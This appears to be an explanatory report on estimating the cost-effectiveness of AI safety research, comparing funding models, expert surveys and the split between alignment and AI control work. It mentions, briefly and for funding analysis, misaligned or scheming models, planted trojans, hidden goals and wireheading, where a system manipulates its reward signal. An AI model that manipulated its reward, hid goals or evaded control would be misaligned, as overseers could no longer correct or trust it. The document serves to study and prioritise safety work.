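The harm from losing a warning depends on how people would have responded to it. Suppose a technique has a 10% chance of preventing an incident that would have led governments to reduce the risk by 0.2 percentage points. In expectation, losing that warning adds 200 microdooms. *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) implies a much lower figure, because even COVID-19 didn't lead governments to prepare adequately for future pandemics. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* adds that the reaction to a clear warning might backfire.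 People may also disagree about whether an incident was a warning. Gwern, quoted in a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", since others may see only a minor bug that is easy to fix.

OpenAI's two-week pause in training after the Hugging Face break-in suggests that warnings have some value. But the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development, as Gan notes. Researchers can also demonstrate dangers without waiting for an accident, for example by removing a safety method from a test model and publishing how the model behaves. If a demonstration persuades people as well as an incident would, preventing the incident doesn't sacrifice the value of a warning.

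### When safety leads to a worse failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) make the most general argument of this kind in *AI Safety*. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet above the ground and asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. Giving her the chalk turns a few broken bones into a probable death. The same reasoning applies to AI if four premises are true:

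1. A safety failure will certainly occur. (They suggest defining a failure as an event that kills at least 10,000 people.)
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. With safety measures, AI is expected to be more powerful at its first failure than without them.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies to the argument. Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Supporters of mitigation accept that failure is coming but try to limit the damage. Holists look beyond the first failure, and may hope that people will learn from it or that AI will do enough good before it happens to outweigh it.

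They argue against all three on the grounds that safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable the measures can become. They also think safety is harder to scale up than destruction because only safety needs precision. Even if the two were evenly matched on average, a temporary imbalance could cause a disaster, and the later it came, the more damage it would do.

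The first premise matters most. Suppose that without safety work, AI fails early, with a 1% chance of extinction, and that with safety work, any failure comes later, with a 5% chance of extinction. If failure is certain in both cases, the safety work multiplies the risk by five. But if the work has a better than 80% chance of preventing failure, it reduces the risk. Failure is close to certain only if the danger continues indefinitely. Gan's model assumes instead that the danger ends once companies have the most capable AI under control, perhaps because that AI can help align its successors.

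Cappelen and colleagues concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a good idea because, although they would help the climber go higher, they would also let her slow her fall. They also concede that minimising the first disaster can be the wrong goal. If a terrorist will attack a village, a town and a city, and only the village can be saved, saving it makes the first attack larger but still saves lives.

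In a LessWrong discussion of *AI Safety*, one reader objected that the argument ignores the main proposal of many people worried about AI, which is to stop building more powerful systems. In the climbing analogy, this means asking the climber to come down. Another reader admitted that the argument applied to his own alignment methods.

### When the sign is uncertain

Even well-informed people can't tell whether some agendas do more good than harm. A reader of one company's list of neglected alignment approaches proposed adding this uncertainty as a fourth factor alongside scale, neglectedness and solvability. The reader feared that one approach on the list, training AI on signals from people's brains, would encourage wireheading, in which a system manipulates the signal meant to reward good behaviour. Rethink Priorities' cost-effectiveness model already has a parameter for harmful outcomes.

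Suppose an agenda has a 60% chance of averting 500 microdooms and a 40% chance of adding 400. Its expected benefit is

60% × 500 − 40% × 400 = 140 microdooms

If the chance of a good outcome were 40% instead, the agenda would add 40 microdooms. The break-even chance is about 44%, so a funder who estimates the chance at 60% could do harm without being very wrong.

Finding out first whether an agenda reduces or adds risk can be worth more than the agenda itself. A funder who knew the answer would support the agenda only if it reduced risk, for an expected benefit of 60% × 500, or 300 microdooms. A study that reliably settled the question before the work began would therefore raise the expected benefit by 160 microdooms, from 140 to 300.

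## Complete models and what they output

Few published models of AI safety work go from inputs to a final figure, and most of those estimate the value of the whole field or one very large project. The 2023 microdoom model and the 2022 career table estimate the value of adding one person to the field. Rethink Priorities, the Center for AI Safety and Jones have each built a larger model. Rethink Priorities' model gives results in years of healthy life, the Center for AI Safety's in years of research, and Jones's as a share of national income, so comparing them takes some work.

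### A multibillion-dollar alignment project

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, released a model in 2023 for comparing work on global health, farmed animals and existential risk. A user enters a range for each quantity. The software draws a random value from every range, calculates the result, and repeats this 150,000 times, a method known as Monte Carlo simulation. The output is the years of healthy life gained per $1,000.

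One of the ready-made examples is a huge project against AI misalignment that costs $8 billion to $20 billion. By default, it has a 97.3% chance of having no effect on the risk. If it does have an effect, it has a 70% chance of lowering the risk and a 30% chance of raising it. An increase would be 30% as large as the reduction from a success.

Each simulation then models one possible future. The project gets no credit if no catastrophe was coming, or if one happens anyway. If it prevents extinction, it gets credit for everyone who lives afterwards, by default for up to a thousand years. When one user ran the model on the default settings, the project made no difference in more than 99.6% of simulations. But the average gain was 154 years of healthy life per $1,000, compared with 21 for programmes that just meet the standard of GiveWell, a charity evaluator.

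That average depends on a few simulations. One commenter guessed that a typical project might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting extinction, in which case it would do so in only one or two of the 150,000 simulations. Rethink Priorities found that when the model counts a longer future, the average can be positive in one run and negative in the next, and it stabilizes only after billions of simulations.

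The global health figures come from evaluators such as GiveWell, but those for the AI project are assumptions. The team had hoped to choose defaults that reflected the best evidence and expert opinion, but its members couldn't agree, and one told a commenter to put "very little trust" in the defaults.

### The dispute over 3%

Another commenter objected that more than $8 billion ought to buy better than a 3% chance of success. A member of the team replied that alignment might be too hard for any amount of money to solve, or so easy that nobody would need this project. He added that even if the difficulty lay in between, getting developers to adopt the solution would be a daunting political problem. But he found it plausible that spending that much would have more than a 3% chance of having some effect, though less than a 70% chance of having a good one.

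Their disagreement might really be about how much everyone else spends on alignment. In the log-uniform model from earlier, suppose that solving alignment costs between $1 billion and $1 trillion, with each doubling equally likely, and that the project spends $14 billion (these numbers are invented). If everyone else together spends only $1 billion, the project adds 39 percentage points to the chance of a solution. If everyone else spends $50 billion, it adds 3.6 points. So 3% is far too low for a project that works almost alone, unless adoption is very unlikely, but reasonable for one that joins a large effort.

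The commenter calculated that, after some further multipliers, the project would reduce existential risk by about 0.6% over the next century. A third participant pointed out two mistakes. The 3% was really 2.7%, and it was the chance of any effect, so the chance of a good effect was only 70% of that, or 1.9%. The calculation also left out the possibility of harm. If the commenter had counted the whole 3% as success, a success must remove about 20% of the risk, and the corrected figure is

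2.7% × (70% − 30% × 30%) × 20% = 0.33%

or little more than half the original.

Neither figure is clearly absolute or relative. An absolute fall of 0.6 percentage points is 6,000 microdooms, or 0.3 to 0.75 microdooms per million dollars. But if the project removes 0.6% of a 10% risk, it averts only 600, or 0.03 to 0.075 per million dollars.

The relative reading fits the model better, because Rethink Priorities measures a project's effect as a proportional reduction in yearly risk. The result of 154 years per $1,000 also supports it. Eight billion people living for a thousand years would have 8 trillion years of life in total, so averting one microdoom is worth 8 million years. A million dollars buys 154,000 years, or about 0.02 microdooms. This check is rough, since humanity might die out for another reason within the thousand years, and the model also counts the benefit of preventing smaller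 disasters. But the check would have to be off by a factor of at least 15 for the absolute reading to be right.

### Giving less weight to unlikely successes

An average counts a tiny chance of saving everyone as equal to a certainty of saving proportionally fewer people. Many donors don't want to gamble like that, so the model also outputs scores that give extra weight to bad outcomes or wasted money. For the AI project, these scores ranged from −56 to 154. A negative score means a donor with that attitude to risk would rather not fund the project, even though its average benefit is positive.

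In a companion report, Rethink Priorities (2023) studied twelve hypothetical $100 million projects, counting only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years. The report calls three implausibly effective. The other nine reduce risk by an expected 0.2 to 7.2 hundredths of a percentage point per billion dollars, which is 0.02 to 0.72 microdooms per million dollars. A project that reduced risk by 0.15 microdooms per million dollars would do about ten times as much good per dollar as buying mosquito nets through the Against Malaria Foundation.

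But the projects with a 45% chance of being harmful if they had any effect all scored below zero for a donor who was even slightly averse to wasting money or doing harm. Projects with a 90% chance of being beneficial if they had an effect could still score above zero for a donor with low to moderate aversion. The large AI project lies between the two groups, with a 70% chance of being beneficial if it has an effect.

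Rethink Priorities has since built a newer model, which it uses to divide donations among charitable funds. *How the Donor Compass model works* gives an example in which a fund for AI safety scores about 10^30, because the model counts people who might live more than 500 years from now. The example then applies a sceptical weighting, which counts outcomes fully up to the 97.5th percentile and reduces the weight of better ones to zero by the 99.9th. GiveWell's score falls only from 20,024 to 19,796, but the AI fund's becomes −2.7 × 10^31, because nearly all of its positive value came from the best 2.5% of outcomes.

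Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* acknowledges that AI's share of extinction risk, and how much particular work can reduce that risk, are uncertain assumptions. An estimator therefore can't get either quantity from the model.

### Research years instead of risk

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, avoided this difficulty by commissioning models that stop earlier in the chain. They cover field-building programmes, which bring people into AI safety research or move researchers to more useful topics. The models' output is measured in quality-adjusted research years.

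One such unit is a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. (Adversarial robustness is the study of how to protect AI models from inputs designed to fool them.) The work also has to happen now. For anyone else, the model multiplies

scientist-equivalence × ability × (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI, added up over a career of up to 60 years)

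It does this with and without the programme, and the difference is the programme's benefit.

The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) begins with a simplified case. A programme spends $100,000 on 100 researchers, each of whom then has a 1% chance of working for 60 years on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. The expected gain is 0.6 research years per person and 60 in total, or 600 per million dollars.

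The real cases need many more judgements. One programme was a $5,200 social event at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Under the simple assumptions, it produced an estimated 180 research years. Counting a professor as ten scientists, and an engineer or current doctoral student as a tenth of a scientist, raised this to 400. Adjusting for the guests' expected shift towards more relevant research topics raised it to 2,100. Allowing for lower productivity, people leaving the field and the lower value of later research then reduced it to 150.

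| Programme | Cost | Quality-adjusted research years | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| One very able scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The scientist in the last row works on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model. She gets a weight of ten for ability and ten for relevance, so a year of her work counts as about a hundred before discounting.

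The social event looks 170 times as good as hiring her, mainly because it cost about $15 per guest. The Center for AI Safety doesn't conclude that funders should pay only for social events, since such an event can't absorb much more money. The result also depends on a very small change in what each guest works on, which nobody measured. The modellers asked practitioners what they believed about such changes and adjusted the answers for consistency, which they call "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter".

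The time discount can reverse a comparison between programmes for students and for professionals. By default, research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, so one year of research today is worth six years of research eight years from now. If research instead becomes 20% more valuable each year, as someone might think because better models will be available to study, one year of research today is worth 0.23 years of research eight years from now.

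The modellers considered estimating the effect on existential risk directly. The Center for AI Safety agrees that this would make programmes easier to compare with other work, but it would require strong assumptions about how research years make the outcome safer. Data is more informative about how many people a programme reaches and what they work on afterwards. An organisation can also influence those things and see the results sooner.

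Research years are a sensible unit for someone deciding between a workshop and a prize. If every research year averts the same amount of risk, that amount cancels from the comparison. But the unit gives no value to the work of a politician or lobbyist, so it can't be used to judge whether a workshop is better than a campaign for regulation. It also doesn't show whether any of the programmes is worth its cost.

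### Jones's price for the risk

Jones works in the opposite direction, starting from the value of avoiding a catastrophe and asking how much society should spend. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when setting safety rules. By that standard, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

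The effectiveness of spending is still an assumption. In the central case, the initial risk is 1%, spending can reduce it to 0.5% at the lowest, and spending a whole year's GDP would reduce it to 0.75%.

With these values, the best plan in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, with the initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2% and the other inputs varying widely. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of simulations. In 33% it was zero, because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. These results don't count future generations. Gilson (2026) puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year and quotes Jones as saying that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

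The central result is hard to reconcile with the value of life the model assumes. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, but at $10 million a life, a 0.33 percentage point fall in risk is worth $33,000 per person. In the model, the spending reduces risk for ten years, but the calculation appears to compare the benefit with only one year of lost consumption, which seems to explain the mismatch.

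If the calculation includes all ten years of cost, the best level of spending in the central case is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile only if the initial risk is above roughly 2.4%. Counting one future generation, as Jones does in one variant, triples the value of survival and lowers that threshold to about 0.8%. Large spending can therefore still be justified after this correction, but only with a risk higher than 1% or some concern for people not yet born. Fewer of the simulations would justify spending 1% of GDP.

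### Converting the results to one unit

Jones's central plan averts 3,300 microdooms and costs about $49 trillion, ignoring economic growth. That is $15 billion per microdoom, compared with NunoSempere's maximum price of $54,000.

| Model | Risk it starts from | Microdooms per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, AI project, 0.6% read as absolute | not needed | 0.3 to 0.75 |
| Rethink Priorities, AI project, 0.6% read as relative | 10% (chosen for illustration) | 0.03 to 0.075 |
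| Rethink Priorities, nine hypothetical projects | not needed | 0.02 to 0.72 |
| Jones, central plan | 1% | 0.00007 |
| Center for AI Safety | none | no conversion without a further assumption |

If the risk reductions are read as relative, the AI project averts 400 to 1,100 times as much risk per dollar as Jones's plan. A factor of ten comes from the baseline risk, which is 10% for the AI project and 1% for Jones's plan.

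Most of the remaining difference comes from each model's assumption about how much spending reduces risk. Society would have to spend about $540 billion to remove 0.6% of the risk in Jones's model, which is 27 to 67 times the cost of the AI project. Jones's plan is also large enough that its later spending achieves less than its first few hundred billion dollars, which accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.6. No experiment or historical record supports either assumption about effectiveness, so the huge gap between the results comes from a difference between two guesses.

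If the 0.6% were an absolute reduction in risk, the models would be impossible to reconcile. In Jones's model, no amount of spending can remove more than half of a 1% risk, or 5,000 microdooms. The AI project would avert 6,000 microdooms for less than 0.1% of one year's US GDP.

To convert the Center for AI Safety's results into microdooms, an estimator has to assume how many microdooms a quality-adjusted research year averts. If it averts a tenth of a microdoom (an invented figure), the scientist who studies trojans averts 17 microdooms per million dollars, and her salary costs slightly more per microdoom than NunoSempere's maximum. If it averts a ten-thousandth of a microdoom, she averts 0.017 per million dollars, close to the relative reading of the AI project. Nothing in the models favours one rate over the other. The Center for AI Safety also warns that a programme's benefit could differ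 more than a thousandfold between two plausible views of which topics are relevant, even before any conversion to microdooms.

### Why single agendas are missing

None of these models describes how an alignment technique would work. Rethink Priorities gives its modelled AI project a budget and a chance of success but no method, so an interpretability project and an AI control project would look the same unless the user gave them different numbers. Jones models spending of any kind, including on measures that involve no research. Christiano's estimate for ARC concerns a single agenda, but it is an overall judgement rather than a calculation with separate inputs.

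Of the three, the research-year models come closest to assessing a particular agenda, through their relevance weight. Trojan detection has a weight of 10, and power aversion, which means making models less inclined to seek power, has a weight of 100. In the formula used here, that one number would have to cover the threat share, the chance of success, adoption and effectiveness. The Center for AI Safety estimated a benefit of 26 research years for the trojan detection prize and 490 for a hypothetical power-aversion prize modelled on it, which would cost $15,000 less. Nearly all of the difference came from the choice of weight.

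## Comparing agendas and dividing effort between them

A funder usually has several agendas to choose from and enough money for more than one. How to divide the money depends on the marginal impact of work on each agenda, not on the agenda's total value.

### The rule of equal marginal value

Suppose one more researcher would avert 40 microdooms on one agenda and 20 on another. Moving a researcher from the second to the first would then avert about 20 more. As researchers move, the first agenda becomes more crowded and the second less so, which narrows the difference in how much one more researcher would avert on each. Moving people stops reducing risk once an additional researcher would reduce it equally on every agenda.

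With logarithmic returns, where each doubling of effort removes the same amount of risk, the rule gives a simple formula. If a doubling removes d, one more unit of work on top of x units removes

d ÷ (x × ln 2)

Making this equal for agendas A and B gives

effort on A ÷ effort on B = d for A ÷ d for B

so each agenda should get effort in proportion to the risk it removes per doubling.

In a hypothetical example, agendas A and B both address a baseline risk of 20%. Doubling effort on A raises its chance of success by 10 percentage points. With 50% adoption and 40% effectiveness, that removes 0.4 percentage points of risk, or 4,000 microdooms. Doubling effort on B raises its chance of success by 5 points, which removes 2,000 microdooms with 80% adoption and 25% effectiveness. Of 300 researchers, 200 should therefore work on A and 100 on B.

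| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Next person on A averts | Next person on B averts | Total compared with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 38 | 19 | 490 lower |
| 200 | 100 | 29 | 29 | – |
| 299 | 1 | 19 | 2,000 | about 11,000 lower |

The even split is only slightly worse than the best one, since 300 people divided evenly achieve as much as 283 divided two to one. Putting nearly everyone on the better agenda is far worse, although a logarithmic curve probably exaggerates what the first few people achieve, and so exaggerates this loss.

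Effort in the formula means all the work on an agenda, past and future. If A has already had 1,000 researcher-years and B only 100, and a funder can pay for 300 more, all 300 should go to B. Even then, B will have had less than half as much work as A.

The rule can mislead when returns aren't diminishing. If each agenda needed 200 researchers before it produced anything, putting 150 on each would equalize marginal value at zero and achieve nothing.

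### Scores from 2020 and 2022

There are almost no estimates of the risk removed per doubling for real agendas, but several people have scored research areas on simpler scales. In 2020, a researcher who had spent two years writing about AI and existential safety gave ten areas scores out of 10 on measures including educational value, meaning what the work teaches the person doing it about existential safety. He called the scores entirely subjective.

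| Area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability in unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning human preferences | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Training many agents together | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Theory of agents | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
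| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Algorithms for group decisions | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

The first two areas scored lowest because companies will fund that research anyway, since they need reliable products that please their customers. He thought extra progress there would mostly bring powerful AI into use sooner, leaving less time for treaties. The areas at the bottom of the table help meet what he called governance demands, such as public pressure for AI to be fair or not to cause extinction. A company can't easily dismiss a demand as impossible once researchers have published a way to meet it.

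Christiano, whose work on human feedback was among the examples of preference learning, objected in the comments, first about how companies decide when to release a product. Suppose they release it once its reliability and speed add up to 10 points on an invented scale. Research that raises reliability from 5 to 7 then lets them release it at a speed of 3 instead of 5, so the released product is more reliable than it would have been without the research. The scorer replied that he treated reliability as roughly the only factor, in which case better research changes the release date but not the product.

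Christiano also pointed to a direct benefit that the low scores seemed to leave out. If developers can better control what their systems try to do, very capable systems are less likely to do things that nobody wants. He suspected that he and the scorer disagreed mostly because they had different estimates of how large the various risks are. The scorer's answers support this, since he attributed the largest part of the existential risk he estimated to causes other than a system being misaligned with its users or creators. His helpfulness scores therefore depend on how he divided the risk among threats, and someone who expects most of the danger to come from misaligned systems can't use them unchanged.

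*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) offers a sheet of 15 questions that researchers can answer about their own papers. It covers many of the formula's factors without numbers. Researchers describe the hazards their work addresses and a disaster it might prevent. They tick a box if the approach strongly trades off against a model's usefulness, which would make competing companies reluctant to adopt it. They also describe how the work could hasten dangerous AI. On one completed sheet, about a method for making models harder to fool, the box for competitive pressure is ticked because the method makes models less accurate and much more expensive to train. The sheet can expose a weak point in an agenda, but the ticks have no weights, so a funder can't add them up to choose between two papers.

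Hendrycks and Mazeika also rated 12 problems from one to three dots on importance, neglectedness and tractability. Power aversion got three, three and two dots. Transparency, which includes interpretability, got three, one and one. In the 2020 scores, interpretability also came out as very helpful but got 6 out of 10 for neglect, so the two assessments differ mainly on how neglected the field was.

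To set budgets from the dots, a funder has to decide how much more two dots mean than one. Under the proportional rule, importance times tractability sets an agenda's eventual share of the effort, and neglectedness only shows where the next person should go. Power aversion and transparency both have three dots for importance, but power aversion has two for tractability and transparency has one. Power aversion therefore deserves twice as much effort as transparency if two dots mean twice as much as one, and ten times as much if each extra dot means a tenfold increase.

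### The 2025 expert survey

The most systematic ranking comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 did so. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated how far they agreed with two statements about each area:

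- Importance: solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25 and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each question. The table shows the top four and three others, with the number of ratings in brackets.

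| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting the abilities that emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming and related abilities | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
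| 15 | Control of untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |
| 44 | Access control and hardened interfaces | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 47 | Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) | 12.89 |

A single rating could change the order at the top. If one of the three people who gave the first area a 5 for importance had given it a 4, that area would have come third. The ranking also compares scores from different people, most of whom rated only their own specialities, and because the survey was anonymous, no one could check whether they favoured their own work. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as directional. Their list of the 15 most promising areas is meant to include only areas averaging at least 4 on both questions, but two of the 15 average below 4 on tractability.

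Averages can also hide wide disagreement. Building AI with an architecture that allows proofs of safety scored a fairly high 3.92 for importance, but opinions varied more than for any other area. Monitoring AI agents was among the areas with the most agreement.

The survey defines tractability by what a fixed sum of $10 million would achieve. That sum achieves more in a field that has hardly any money, so the promise score already partly reflects neglectedness. The score is closer to the value of the next grant than to an area's proper share of all funding. The fixed sum also counts against projects that need a lot of money before they produce anything. Access control ranks 44th even though its importance score is among the highest, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments could fund such areas on a larger scale. The scores measure how strongly respondents agree, so a 4 for importance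 doesn't mean twice the risk reduction of a 2. An area that would prevent many $10 billion accidents might also do little to prevent extinction.

O'Brien and colleagues hoped to keep the survey continuously updated. Some later work addresses similar questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out priorities by policy area. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* presents a paper written with the research organisation RAND and informed by more than 20 experts. The paper lists the ten most important priorities in AI security separately from the ten most cost-effective. The most cost-effective are shared foundations such as assessment protocols and incident response practices. The most important tend to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research, and many are also among the hardest to carry out.

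The 59 leaders and researchers who gave forecasts for human-level AI in February 2026 also said whether people working on existential risk should direct more or less of their resources to each threat. For takeovers by humans using AI, 43 wanted more. For takeovers by misaligned AI, the average answer was slightly below "no change", although those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards more. These answers don't show that the respondents thought misalignment was a small threat, since a very important field can already have enough people. One commenter pointed out that the question was ambiguous. Some respondents may have wanted every field to grow, while others may have divided a fixed total between threats.

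### From equal marginal value to 50/50

In *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* (2024), the alignment researcher Xu applied the rule to alignment and AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from misaligned models. He argued that people should move between the two until one more unit of research on either would lower the probability of doom equally. He guessed, "naively", that the best split among his readers was close to 50/50. On that guess, a reader working on alignment had about a 45% chance of doing more good by switching to control.

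If moving 45% of the alignment researchers to control would produce an even split, about 91% of his readers must have been working on alignment and 9% on control. The 45% is the share of alignment researchers who should move, not necessarily the probability that any one of them should. If researchers are interchangeable and an even split is best, any alignment researcher would do more good by switching until the split is even. The 45% is a personal probability only if people differ in how well each kind of work suits them.

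With logarithmic returns, the rule leads to a 50/50 split only if doubling the effort on control removes as much risk as doubling the effort on alignment. If doubling alignment effort removed four times as much, the best split would be 80/20, and only 12% of the alignment researchers should move. They should all stay only if it removed at least ten times as much. So the advice that some people should switch holds even if Xu's guess is far off, but the advice that nearly half should switch requires the guess to be roughly right.

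A better argument for an even split is that a takeover by misaligned AI requires both alignment and control to fail, so its probability is the product of two chances of failure. If each doubling of effort on either side cuts that side's chance of failure by the same proportion, say a tenth, an even split minimises the product, whatever the two chances are at the start. Xu gives no evidence that the proportions are equal. But someone with no idea which agenda is more productive could still choose 50/50, because the loss from choosing wrongly is limited. If the right split were two to one in either direction, an even split would waste about 6% of the effort, and if it were ten to one, about a third.

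Xu also argued that control was neglected and seemed easier to make progress on, because security experts already knew a lot about stopping insiders from stealing secrets. It also seemed more likely to be adopted, because a control scheme comes with an argument that security professionals could check. He added that control research might be easier for AI to automate. That would make control more likely to succeed in time, but it would weaken the case for people to do the work now.

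One reader replied that Xu had combined two ideas, the broad goal of staying safe with misaligned AI and a narrower approach that assumes the worst about what happens inside a model. The even split seemed reasonable to this reader for the broad goal, but the arguments that control is tractable applied mainly to the narrower approach. Another participant, who had worked on the narrower approach, regretted focusing on it so much. He had valued it because it allowed a clear, cautious case that a system was safe, but had come to think companies probably wouldn't make such cases. If he is right, control's advantage in adoption is smaller than Xu thought.

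A third reader doubted that control research would make much difference. They argued that if many AI systems compete and none can cause a catastrophe alone, companies will develop control for commercial reasons, so research now adds little beyond what companies would do anyway. A funder could accept this argument and still agree with the rule. Someone else thought the reader had considered too few of the ways the next ten years might go, and expected control to be important for surviving them.

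Xu noted that some research, including interpretability and methods for overseeing AI, serves both purposes. Anyone who counts researchers to check whether the split is even must first decide how to classify the people doing this work.

### Substitutes and complements

Independent safeguards are partial substitutes, because each leaves less risk for the other to remove. For example, two safeguards that would each remove half of a risk alone would remove 75% of it together.

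Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in a unit that allows for this. A safeguard that works with probability p has

−log₁₀(1 − p)

Reliability can be measured in "nines", so 90% is one nine and 99% is two. The nines of independent safeguards add together. A safeguard that works half the time has about 0.3 nines, so two of them have about 0.6, which is 75% reliability.

They also argue that further nines don't have steeply diminishing returns when the danger is existential. For a single dangerous event, the first nine cuts the probability of catastrophe from 100% to 10%, and the second only from 10% to 1%. But if the danger recurs every year, cutting the yearly risk from 10% to 1% extends humanity's expected survival from about 10 years to about 100. A funder who expects the danger to recur will therefore value a second safeguard much more than a funder who expects a single critical moment.

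Other results are complements, worth more together than apart. In a hypothetical example, one agenda would detect hidden goals and another would remove them once found. Together they would eliminate 60% of a 10% risk, but neither would reduce it alone. Each has a 20% chance of success, and adoption is certain. Raising one agenda's chance to 30% averts 1,200 microdooms, and raising both averts 3,000, which is 600 more than the sum of the two separate gains. Someone who scores either agenda on the assumption that the other will fail would wrongly give it zero.

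When two agendas are complements, effort should usually go to the one less likely to succeed. If the removal method had an 80% chance of success and the detector 20%, raising the detector's chance by ten percentage points would avert 4,800 microdooms, while the same increase for the removal method would avert only 1,200.

Alignment and control can be both substitutes and complements. If alignment were certain to work, control would have nothing to prevent. But Xu also expects control to let developers safely use imperfectly aligned AI for alignment research, in which case progress on control makes alignment more likely to succeed.

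A ranked list scores each agenda separately, so its top entries may not be the best combination. Suppose agenda A would remove 50% of a risk, B 45% and C 20%. B prevents only catastrophes that A would also prevent, while C works independently of both. A funder who takes the top two removes 50% of the risk, but A and C together would remove 60%. This could affect the 2025 survey, where nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms, because some may catch the same failures. A test that finds a danger also reduces the risk only if the developer can fix the model or is willing to hold it back.

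Recomputing the baseline after each choice keeps a funder from paying twice for the same protection, but it can miss agendas that reduce risk more together than separately. If D and E each remove none of the risk alone but would remove 70% of it together, neither will be the best next choice, so the funder has to score them as a pair.

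## How far the answer moves when the inputs change

Every input to these estimates is uncertain, and multiplying them usually gives an answer more uncertain than any single input. A funder needs to know how wide the range of answers is and whether any answer within it would change the decision.

### How uncertainty passes through a product

The team in the invented example averages 10% × 2 points × 50% × 30%, or 300 microdooms. Suppose the estimator's 90% confidence interval for each factor spans a tenfold range, such as 3.2% to 32% for the baseline risk. Suppose also that the four factors are independent and lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of each follows a bell curve.

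The product then has a 90% range of a hundredfold, from 30 to 3,000 microdooms. The range is narrower than ten-thousandfold because the four factors are unlikely to all be low or all be high. If they are independent, the variances of their logarithms add, so four equal variances give the product's logarithm twice the standard deviation of each factor's. Doubling the width on a logarithmic scale turns a tenfold range into a hundredfold one.

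The average also moves away from the middle. Each logarithm has a standard deviation of ln 10 ÷ 3.29, or 0.70, so the logarithm of the product has one of σ = 1.40. For a lognormal quantity,

mean ÷ median = e^(σ²/2) = e^0.98 = 2.7

If 300 microdooms is the median, the mean is about 800. The true value would be below 800 about three times in four, and the best tenth of cases contributes more than half of the mean.

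Multiplying four medians understates expected risk reduction, which is a mean. At NunoSempere's threshold, a reduction of 300 microdooms justifies spending about $16 million, and 800 justifies about $43 million. No correction is needed if the four inputs are already means and vary independently, because the mean of the product is then the product of the means. People who give a "best guess" rarely specify whether it is a median or a mean.

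The lognormal approximation fails for probabilities that aren't small. A tenfold range around a 50% chance of adoption runs from 16% to 158%, and about one draw in six is above 100%. One remedy is to put the range on the odds instead. Odds of one to one with a tenfold range correspond to probabilities from 24% to 76%, with a mean of exactly 50%. Treating adoption this way and leaving the other factors unchanged lowers the team's mean from 800 to about 630 microdooms.

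### Inputs that move together

If AI progress is slow, researchers have longer to finish and developers have longer to apply the result, so the chances of success and adoption may both be high. Correlations like this widen the range of the product. The table shows the lognormal example with the same correlation between every pair of factors.

| Correlation between factors | Width of the 90% range | Range in microdooms | Mean ÷ median |
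|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100-fold | 30 to 3,000 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | about 1,450-fold | 8 to 11,400 | 12 |
| 1 | 10,000-fold | 3 to 30,000 | 50 |

The upper ends of the last two rows are too high because they include adoption probabilities above 100%. Still, the correlation affects this estimate more than a moderate error in any one factor does.

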